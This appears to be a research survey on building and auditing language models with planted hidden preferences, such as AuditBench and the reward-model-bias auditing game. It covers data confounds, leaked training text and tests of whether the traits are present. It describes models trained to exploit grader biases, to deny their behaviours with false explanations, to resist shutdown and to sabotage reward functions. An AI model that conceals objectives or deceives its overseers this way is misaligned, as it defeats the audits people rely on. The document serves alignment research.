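Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a stylistic habit in responses by searching the training data. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that revealed the "toxic persona" feature, to record which interpretable features each text activated. They looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often but had unrelated labels, which excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

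In a sample of 10,000 Tülu 3 examples, maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompt correlated with the word "hope" in the response, because many maths answers ended with "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the data in batches and listed correlations missed this one. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with artificial correlations among 990 others. Their method recovered the correlations, but whether the language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

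Tülu 3 had learned the phrase, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used. Tülu 3 was most likely to use it when a question had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes did so even when such a question was about code. The phrase had therefore spread beyond maths to prompts with a similar structure. It came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data, and it is unclear whether Ai2 wanted Tülu 3 to learn it. An instruction to favour Italian food could leave a similar trace if it came with a request for, say, a friendly closing line.

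Murray and colleagues counted over 100,000 training examples with this pattern and retrained models after deleting the phrase from some or all of those examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it. The other models used it more often when more of their training examples contained it, as expected from the SFT loss. Deleting an incidental phrase from the trait-bearing responses should therefore keep the trained model from using it, at least when the starting model doesn't already do so.

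### A trained personality and its goblins

ChatGPT provides the closest case to a planted trait with an accidental style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained the models to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality when users selected it. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.

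Responses using the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with it. Some of the models' answers then became SFT data for later models. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

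In the terms used for model organisms, the personality was the trait, the Nerdy prompt was the trigger context, and the goblins were a confounder that also appeared outside that context. Something similar could happen if a researcher used a judge to select the responses that most strongly favour Italian food, and the judge also gave higher scores to responses with exclamation marks. The comparison is limited because the personality was not hidden, the training was reinforcement learning, and mentioning a goblin doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward, so its account of the cause relies on correlations.

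### Inspecting preference data before training

In DPO, the differences between chosen and rejected responses should predict what a model will learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested this on Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which groups of features were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and measured how its answers changed.

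Across the whole data set, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The 58% figure is more relevant here because a hidden preference has a trigger context. Bhalla and colleagues also took their test prompts from Dolci, so neither figure measures how well the method predicts spread to unfamiliar prompts. Ai2 (2026) notes that the work depended on access to individual responses and to models saved at intermediate stages, which few developers publish.

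One of the prompt-specific findings looks much like an accidental model organism. After DPO, the model praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, while its scores on general tests of flattery hardly moved. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, says in *Predictive Data Debugging* that the context was too obscure for ordinary tests to reveal the behaviour easily. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this and three other prompt-specific behaviours. Their best intervention reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links.

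Interventions on formatting were more successful, though it was hard to change one feature alone. Targeting any one of bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes usually reduced the others too. Features that change together may also be learned together, so if the trait-bearing and clean examples are matched only on headings and one set has far more bold text, the model's use of headings might still change.

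#### When cleaning the data does not help

The results in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* seem to contradict the success with "I hope it is correct". They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Even deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

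Their preferred explanation is that the starting model already had these habits and that training it to act as an assistant brought them out. Its earlier training had included Tülu 3's data, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which coding problems didn't produce and filtering reduced. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, filtering out the responsible examples likewise reduced a tendency to comply with harmful requests that OLMo 2 7B had acquired during DPO.

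If the starting model uses bold text in all its answers, bold text doesn't distinguish Italian answers from the rest, and matching only has to avoid creating a difference. Rosser and Lee's result is therefore less discouraging for matching than it first appears.

#### Reading the examples

An expert could instead read through the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well this works. They used automated search to build 6,575 small data sets, each of which changed a model's behaviour in a way its contents didn't suggest. One contained everyday questions and answers, and the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

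Machine learning researchers then read some of the sets and chose the side effect from eight options. In 63% of trials they chose a behaviour that the set did cause, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The search had favoured sets whose effects were hard to predict, so an ordinary set of recipes should be easier to judge.

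Another option is to train a small model first. Ye and colleagues found their data sets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of the sets also had the intended side effect on a model with 14 billion. Only 53% of the most surprising sets worked on all five of the other models tested, compared with 84% of the most predictable ones. A trial run on a small model could therefore catch many side effects with little compute, but not all of them.

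## Hidden-preference models as built

Researchers usually measured how strongly each of the best-known hidden-preference models shows its trait, and some controlled which model wrote the training responses. They reported much less about whether the trait-bearing responses were as good as the clean ones. Some found faults in their data only after training on it.

### A model that plays to its graders

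Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the model that Anthropic's four teams audited, and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained it on documents describing about 50 invented reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they used SFT and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit those biases and hide that it was.

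Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using DPO instead of SFT and reinforcement learning. After training on the documents, the model wrote several responses to each prompt. The researchers varied its instructions and the opening words of the responses to get more or less of the behaviour. A judge model counted the biases each response exploited, and the researchers paired the two responses with the highest counts, as the chosen ones, with the two lowest, as the rejected ones.

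The two responses in each pair therefore share a prompt and a writer, which removes many accidental differences. But the researchers ranked responses only by the number of biases they showed. A response that includes a film recommendation, a country's population and a reminder to vote is probably longer than one without them, and a model trained with DPO easily learns a difference in length. Because the instructions were meant to vary the behaviour, chosen and rejected responses are also likely to have come from different instructions.

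Much of the quality gap comes from this trait itself. In one published conversation, for example, an explanation of photosynthesis gives the efficiency of plants both as a percentage and as odds, and ends by recommending two documentaries.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the DPO data, so the model had seen them only in the documents. After DPO, it exploited these biases more often too. Learning only to write longer answers would not explain this increase, though the model may also have learned to do that. SFT on the high-scoring responses alone generalised less well to the five biases.

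The original and the replica have the same planted objective, but the same audit techniques work differently on them. When Marks and colleagues had the original continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model biases, compared with 1.2% when they had it write the user's next message. Both rates were close to zero for the replica. The two differ in starting model, training method and document format, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

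### The two halves of AuditBench

Anthropic announced AuditBench in March 2026. It contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the model not to disclose them. All of the models play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant made by a fictional company called Nexus Research. Half learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. The question of matching trait-bearing and clean responses arises for the other half, which learned from transcripts.

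Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour, each with an opening message and a plan, and play the user for two turns. A version of Claude Sonnet without the usual training to refuse harmful requests played PRISM-4, under a system prompt that described the behaviour. For the 3,000 general conversations, the same version answered opening messages from UltraChat, a public collection of chats.

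This arrangement matches the writer, the number of conversations and the basic format, but not the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues report how strongly the finished models show their behaviour, how often they confess and how well some of them follow instructions. They don't describe comparing response quality between the demonstrations and the general conversations. That comparison would have needed clean answers to the demonstration prompts, which they also don't describe making.

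A quality gap could have entered in several places, including the planning of the demonstrations. The planning instructions suggest making the user repeatedly hostile to the model's values to bring the behaviour out, while the general conversations had no such plan. If assistants give more defensive or repetitive answers to users who argue with them, the demonstrations will contain more such answers than the general conversations, whatever the trait.

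The system prompt also told Claude to deny having the behaviour and to offer another believable explanation when a user noticed it. AuditBench is meant to include concealment, but as a result of this instruction, evasive answers accompany every trait, including a concern for animals, and appear mostly in the half of the data that shows the trait.

The stated purpose of the general conversations was to capture how a model with the behaviour acts in normal situations, so Claude seems to have written them under the same system prompt as the trait-bearing ones. The two sets would then match exactly in source, but the clean examples would come from a model prompted to have the trait. This should do little harm when the trait has a narrow trigger context, and subliminal learning is less likely because Claude and Llama have different origins. It matters more for the model that is supposed to flatter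 every user, because its general conversations presumably contain flattery too, which would leave no clean examples to match.

The 3,000 scenarios include borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear, so the demonstrations contain some clean answers to prompts that resemble the trigger context. These answers probably helped by showing the model where the behaviour should stop, as the added answers about real inventions did for Tülu 3.

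#### What the prompts give away

In another AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. An automated auditor with normal chat access rarely found it. When the auditor could also have the model write users' messages, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for a document-trained version and 14 of 16 for a transcript-trained one. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the behaviour.

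Transcript training computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so the model learned what kind of user to expect from the context or from what the assistant wrote. Better-written responses would not have hidden this clue. An auditor could find the Italian-food assistant in the same way if training had made it unusually likely to generate user messages asking about dinner.

### User turns in the training targets

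After planting the behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to them. An automated questioner tried to extract confessions, and a language model rewrote the confessing responses to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. The researchers trained some models on the rewritten responses with SFT and others with KTO, labelling the rewritten responses as good and the confessions as bad. For both methods, they also included 1,000 of the original demonstrations, labelled as good for KTO, so that the models would keep their behaviours.

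In the KTO data, the rewriter had edited only the good responses. If it also shortened them or smoothed their tone, KTO would have rewarded those changes too. Reber and colleagues address this problem by rewriting both sides.

Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the audited model failed to stop at the end of its answer and went on to write the user's reply, which often reacted to that answer. All but five of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO.

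The cause was in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's response. These messages were always on the side marked as good, so training rewarded the models for speaking as the user.

The researchers corrected the data, retrained all the affected models and repeated every experiment in the paper. To check the repair, they took the model that had invented the most user turns and sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts, ten of which had produced the fault before. A classifier flagged 66.3% of the responses before the correction and 0.6% after it. The researchers read the responses that were still flagged and found that all were false alarms.

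The scan had also flagged other oddities, but each appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave three of the retrained models four instruction-following tests, and the models kept an average of 95.4% of the starting model's performance. The three models sometimes went off topic or invented facts nobody could know, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4. The researchers regard this as normal for narrow training on a model of this size.

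All three models learned their behaviour from documents, so the result is only weak evidence about the transcripts. A model trained on 3,000 weak demonstrations and 3,000 good general conversations could also do well on a general instruction-following test but still give poor answers in its trigger context.

A quality check on the training responses might have missed the misplaced messages, because a user's follow-up question can be clear, relevant and well written, and a judge that sees only the text has no reason to mark it down. A program that checks whose turn each target comes from would find them all. A person who read a few dozen complete training examples would very likely find at least one, since at a rate of 11.2%, the chance that 40 random pairs contain none is below 1%.

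### Whether the trait is there at all

*AuditBench* reports that every model shows its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applies the stricter test described at the start, which requires a minimum expression rate and a minimum margin over an ordinary model. It tests the smaller versions of the models, which were built from Qwen3-14B with transcripts and KTO.

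Seven of the 13 models passed, including those that invent citations, defend the dignity of objects and withhold help that might harm animals. The six that failed were supposed to defer to mistaken users, flatter, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, leave loopholes in reward functions, and slip messages about AI welfare into synthetic data. Some of these behaviours are subtle by design, and an ordinary assistant already flatters people to some extent, so a wide margin is harder to reach.

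A pass confirms that the model has the trait listed in the answer key, but the model may have learned other things too. For example, a model that invents citations passes whether the rest of its answer is careful or careless. A fail also matters for matching, because when a model shows its trait only weakly, an auditor who identifies the trait may have relied on some other effect of training.

The same researchers built five models of their own, with a design much closer to the shared-prompts arrangement. Each has a fault, such as stopping partway through a list or ignoring a danger the user mentioned, and shows it only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the answer. For each user message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a good response, a faulty response, and two system prompts that were identical except for the clause about review. The researchers also trained five control models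 on the same user messages with only the good responses.

With this design, the topic and the writer can't explain a difference between a model and its control, but the amount of training can. The model that favours short-term pleasures had 7,192 training examples and its control had 3,596, with five passes over the data for each. The other four pairs have the same two-to-one ratio. Any general damage from longer training would therefore be greater in the models with the hidden preference. Repeating the control's examples would have equalised the amount of training.

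### How damaged the models are

In *Your model organisms might be fried*, Arcadia Alignment tested AuditBench, a set of models with trained personalities, and models with emergent misalignment. The researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals, and also measured how well each model predicts ordinary web text and how coherent its preferences are.

To measure coherence, they ask a model many times which of two things it prefers and fit a score to each thing. If $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, coherence is the average over pairs of

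$$\lvert 2P(x \succ y) - 1 \rvert$$

A model that always chooses the same way scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A model that chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time scores 0.6 on that pair. The measure doesn't depend on what the model prefers, so training a model to prefer Italian food doesn't necessarily lower its score.

Nearly all the models scored well below their starting models, and none stayed close on every test. The researchers found two other faults when they read the answers.

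Some models could no longer reason properly before answering. The Qwen model that defers to users produced correctly formed reasoning 56% of the time, down from 100% before training. In the other cases, it began with meaningless fragments or left out the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. An AuditBench author replied that the cause was probably the team's decision to train these models without reasoning, using a new chat template that lacked those markers, and that the team's main results came from the Llama models. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the fault a formatting mismatch, like the default system prompt that spoiled a control model.

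#### Leaked training text

The other fault was that training text appeared in unrelated outputs. When Arcadia Alignment prompted one AuditBench model with "Imagine a world", the model continued with a passage about AI systems like PRISM-4 and their opaque answers. When asked what had inspired an unnamed book's author, the flattery model replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

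When no system prompt mentioned PRISM-4, the Qwen models trained on documents still referred to PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as though it were an established fact.

Those shares imply that roughly 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour for no reason. If an auditor's prompts produced leaks at the same rate, an auditor who read 30 completions would have about a 60% chance of finding the hidden behaviour. The fictional names are a confounder because they appear alongside the behaviour throughout the training documents.

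Another group of researchers replied that they had found such leaks in many public model organisms. They have a model write many completions, then pick those much more predictable to it than to a reference model. With this tool, an automated auditor identified AuditBench behaviours 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best tool in the original study. An auditor who succeeds this way has recovered pieces of the training data, and a model that developed a preference by accident might not leak such pieces.

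#### How much of the evidence holds up

The commenter who found "fried" too strong thought only the loss of coherent preferences pointed to a real problem. In the commenter's view, predicting web text is a poor test for a model trained to be an assistant. The losses on the knowledge test were small and concentrated in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which wouldn't be expected to answer exam questions plainly. Most of the models that followed instructions less well were never meant to follow precise instructions, and one trained to be especially good might be expected to refuse more.

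By this account, the harm depends on what the model is for. A conspicuous personality is acceptable when the aim is to study an extreme one, but it makes a test meant to be hard for auditors too easy.

Later work supports the finding about preferences but weakens the idea that the chat template caused it. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four AuditBench behaviours in both Qwen and Llama by training on documents. They compared the usual method, which trains the finished assistant, with one they call grafting. Grafting trains the model as it was before it became an assistant, then adds the change in weights to the finished assistant. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the four behaviours and measured before any training against confessing.

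| Model | Training on documents | Coherence of preferences | Capability | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 65.3 | 80.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Usual method | 33.4 | 75.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafting | 44.5 | 77.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 84.8 | 78.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Usual method | 41.6 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafting | 73.3 | 72.8 | 42.5 |

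With the usual method, Llama lost about half of its coherence, so the damage isn't limited to Qwen. The models also became worse at distinguishing fact from fiction. The Qwen models assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, up from 1%.

In the comparison with grafting, both methods train on documents about the same behaviours, so differences in writing quality can't explain why one damages the model more. Nutter and colleagues attribute the damage to document training interfering with the training that made the model an assistant. A model could therefore be damaged even if its training examples were perfectly matched for quality.

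Some of grafting's advantage may come from planting a weaker behaviour, especially in Llama. But after training against confessing, the behaviour's strength differed by no more than about two and a half points between the two methods, and the grafted models' preferences were still more coherent, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 11.9 for Llama. Grafting helped capability less, and after that training the grafted Qwen models had lost slightly more capability than the others. Badly written documents could account for part of the damage common to both methods.

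### Matching expression rates in the Italian-food family

How easily an auditor finds an AuditBench behaviour depends heavily on how the model learned it. Across the auditing tools, the automated auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that had SFT against confessing, and 22.2% on transcript-trained models that had KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise how strongly the models show their behaviours, so differences in strength may explain some of that gap.

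Szablewski and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by matching how often their models showed a trait. They built three families of small models: one that prefers Italian food, one that brings up submarines in military discussions, and one that believes false facts about baking cakes. Each family had seven versions that learned the same trait in different ways. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed the trait about equally often on held-out prompts. On a separate set of 435 prompts, every version except a few cake-baking models had a trait rate within six percentage points of its family's reference version.

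The reference version most closely resembles how a developer might give a model a preference by accident. Its trait-bearing pairs were part of the model's ordinary preference training, where they made up about 1.2% of the data in the Italian-food family. The other six versions learned the trait in an additional round of training, using DPO, transcripts or documents. Half of these "mixed" the trait-bearing data with an equal amount of unrelated data. The table shows the Italian-food versions of OLMo 2 1B. Before training, the model favoured Italian food in 3.0% of its answers.

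| How the model learned the trait | Expression rate | Examples seen | Examples with the trait (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ordinary preference training | 11.5% | 378,301 | 4,500 |
| DPO, mixed | 12.9% | 256 | 130 |
| DPO, unmixed | 14.5% | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 9.2% | 3,904 | 1,950 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 11.3% | 1,632 | 1,632 |
| Documents, mixed | 14.0% | 1,152 | 580 |
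| Documents, unmixed | 11.5% | 224 | 224 |

These models have a mild preference for Italian food, favouring it in about one food answer in eight, and none would pass the test that seven AuditBench models passed. A six-point margin is also wide for such low rates. From a starting rate of 3.0%, the weakest version rose by 6.2 points and the strongest by 11.5, so the strongest learned nearly twice as much of the preference. The same margin is less of a concern for the submarine family, whose rates are around 75%.

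Matching the expression rate can also make the versions less alike in other ways. To reach similar rates, one DPO version needed about 130 Italian pairs and the other needed 2,560, at a tenth of the learning rate. If the Italian responses share an incidental habit, such as a cheerful opening line, the two versions will have had very different exposure to it. The difference in learning rates offsets some of this, but the rates were tuned only to equalise the trait.

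Matching expression rates does not match response quality either, because the judge checks only for the trait. Szablewski and colleagues ran some broader checks, but none compared how useful the answers were. In the main analysis, the trained models showed their traits in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts. A language model that read their ordinary output could seldom guess the trait, and the researchers excluded the submarine models for which it could. They also checked a subset of answers for basic coherence.

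They later found a fault in their data. The unrelated examples for the mixed DPO and transcript versions came from a preference dataset in which about 36% of the entries were duplicates. The dialogue dataset that supplied many of the trait-bearing examples had at most 0.5%. The models therefore probably saw some clean examples repeatedly and most trait-bearing ones only once. Their comparisons of mixed and unmixed training reflect this difference as well as the dilution they meant to study.

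In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Szablewski and colleagues said they suspected the models still behaved differently in ways a single rate doesn't capture, and asked readers for better ways to match them. One option would be to use a win rate between the models' answers to the same food questions.

### When only the data source changes

The researchers also tried to detect the traits from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Even at similar expression rates, the versions in a family differed widely in how often the oracle's answers revealed the trait. The version from ordinary preference training was usually among the hardest to detect the trait in, but the rest of the ranking varied between families.

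For the submarine family, Szablewski and colleagues also changed the source of the data. In the original data, a Gemini model had rewritten responses from existing datasets to mention submarines, and the unedited responses were the rejected ones. For the new data, Gemini wrote everything, including the prompts and both responses in each pair, which were supposed to differ only in whether they mentioned submarines. Models trained on the new data were generally harder to interpret, though how much harder depended on the tool and the training method.

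A mismatch between writers would produce that result. In the original pairs, Gemini had processed only the submarine response, so choosing it also meant choosing Gemini's style. In the new pairs, Gemini wrote both responses, so its style should roughly cancel out. The difference in style might have made the trait easier to find by causing a larger or more distinctive change inside the model.

Other explanations are possible, because the prompts changed too. The effect also appeared in models trained on transcripts, which contain no rejected responses for the style to cancel against. For those models, the effect could depend instead on how far the responses are from what the model would normally write. Expression rates also differed. One transcript-trained version mentioned submarines in 76.6% of its answers with the original data and 67.8% with the new data. Szablewski and colleagues didn't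 determine which features of the data were responsible.

### Whether unnatural style makes traits easy to find

Their conjecture about unnatural style comes from a different experiment, in which they used SFT to train new models (the students) on the answers of the existing ones (the teachers). They tuned each student's expression rate to match its teacher's. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning.

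The traits were much harder to find in the students. The activation oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models of the same kind trained on the original data. Accuracy also depended on how the teacher had learned the trait.

| How the teacher learned the trait | Oracle's accuracy on the students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training examples are stylistically unnatural, so a model trained on them changes in ways that have more to do with their style than with Italian food or submarines, and the tools find the model partly by that change. On their account, a student lacks this change because it learns the trait from a teacher's answers, written in the teacher's ordinary style, instead of from the original examples.

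The differences between teachers partly fit this account. DPO on pairs that differ in little except the trait should leave a model's general style mostly unchanged, so its answers would pass on little besides the trait. A teacher trained on transcripts also learns their style and would pass some of it on, which would explain why its students were easier to read. But then a teacher's outputs can keep some of the original style, so training on them wouldn't always remove it.

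However, the students differ from the other models in more than style. They learned from a model of another family and through an extra round of generation. The teacher's answers also contain the trait only as often as the teacher expresses it, so most of the training answers in the Italian-food family don't favour Italian food. Having the trait in a smaller share of the answers could make it harder to find regardless of style, although mixing unrelated data into the other models' training didn't reliably do so. In eight comparisons among the OLMo models, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

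A more direct test would keep the model and the method fixed and change only the writing. Gemini could write one set of Italian responses, and the starting model could write another, given a short instruction to recommend an Italian dish. The researcher would filter both sets to the same quality and train one model on each until both models expressed the preference at the same rate. If the conjecture is right, the oracle should find the trait less often in the model trained on its own style. A third set, in the starting model's style but with the timings missing, would show whether poor quality also makes the trait easier to find.
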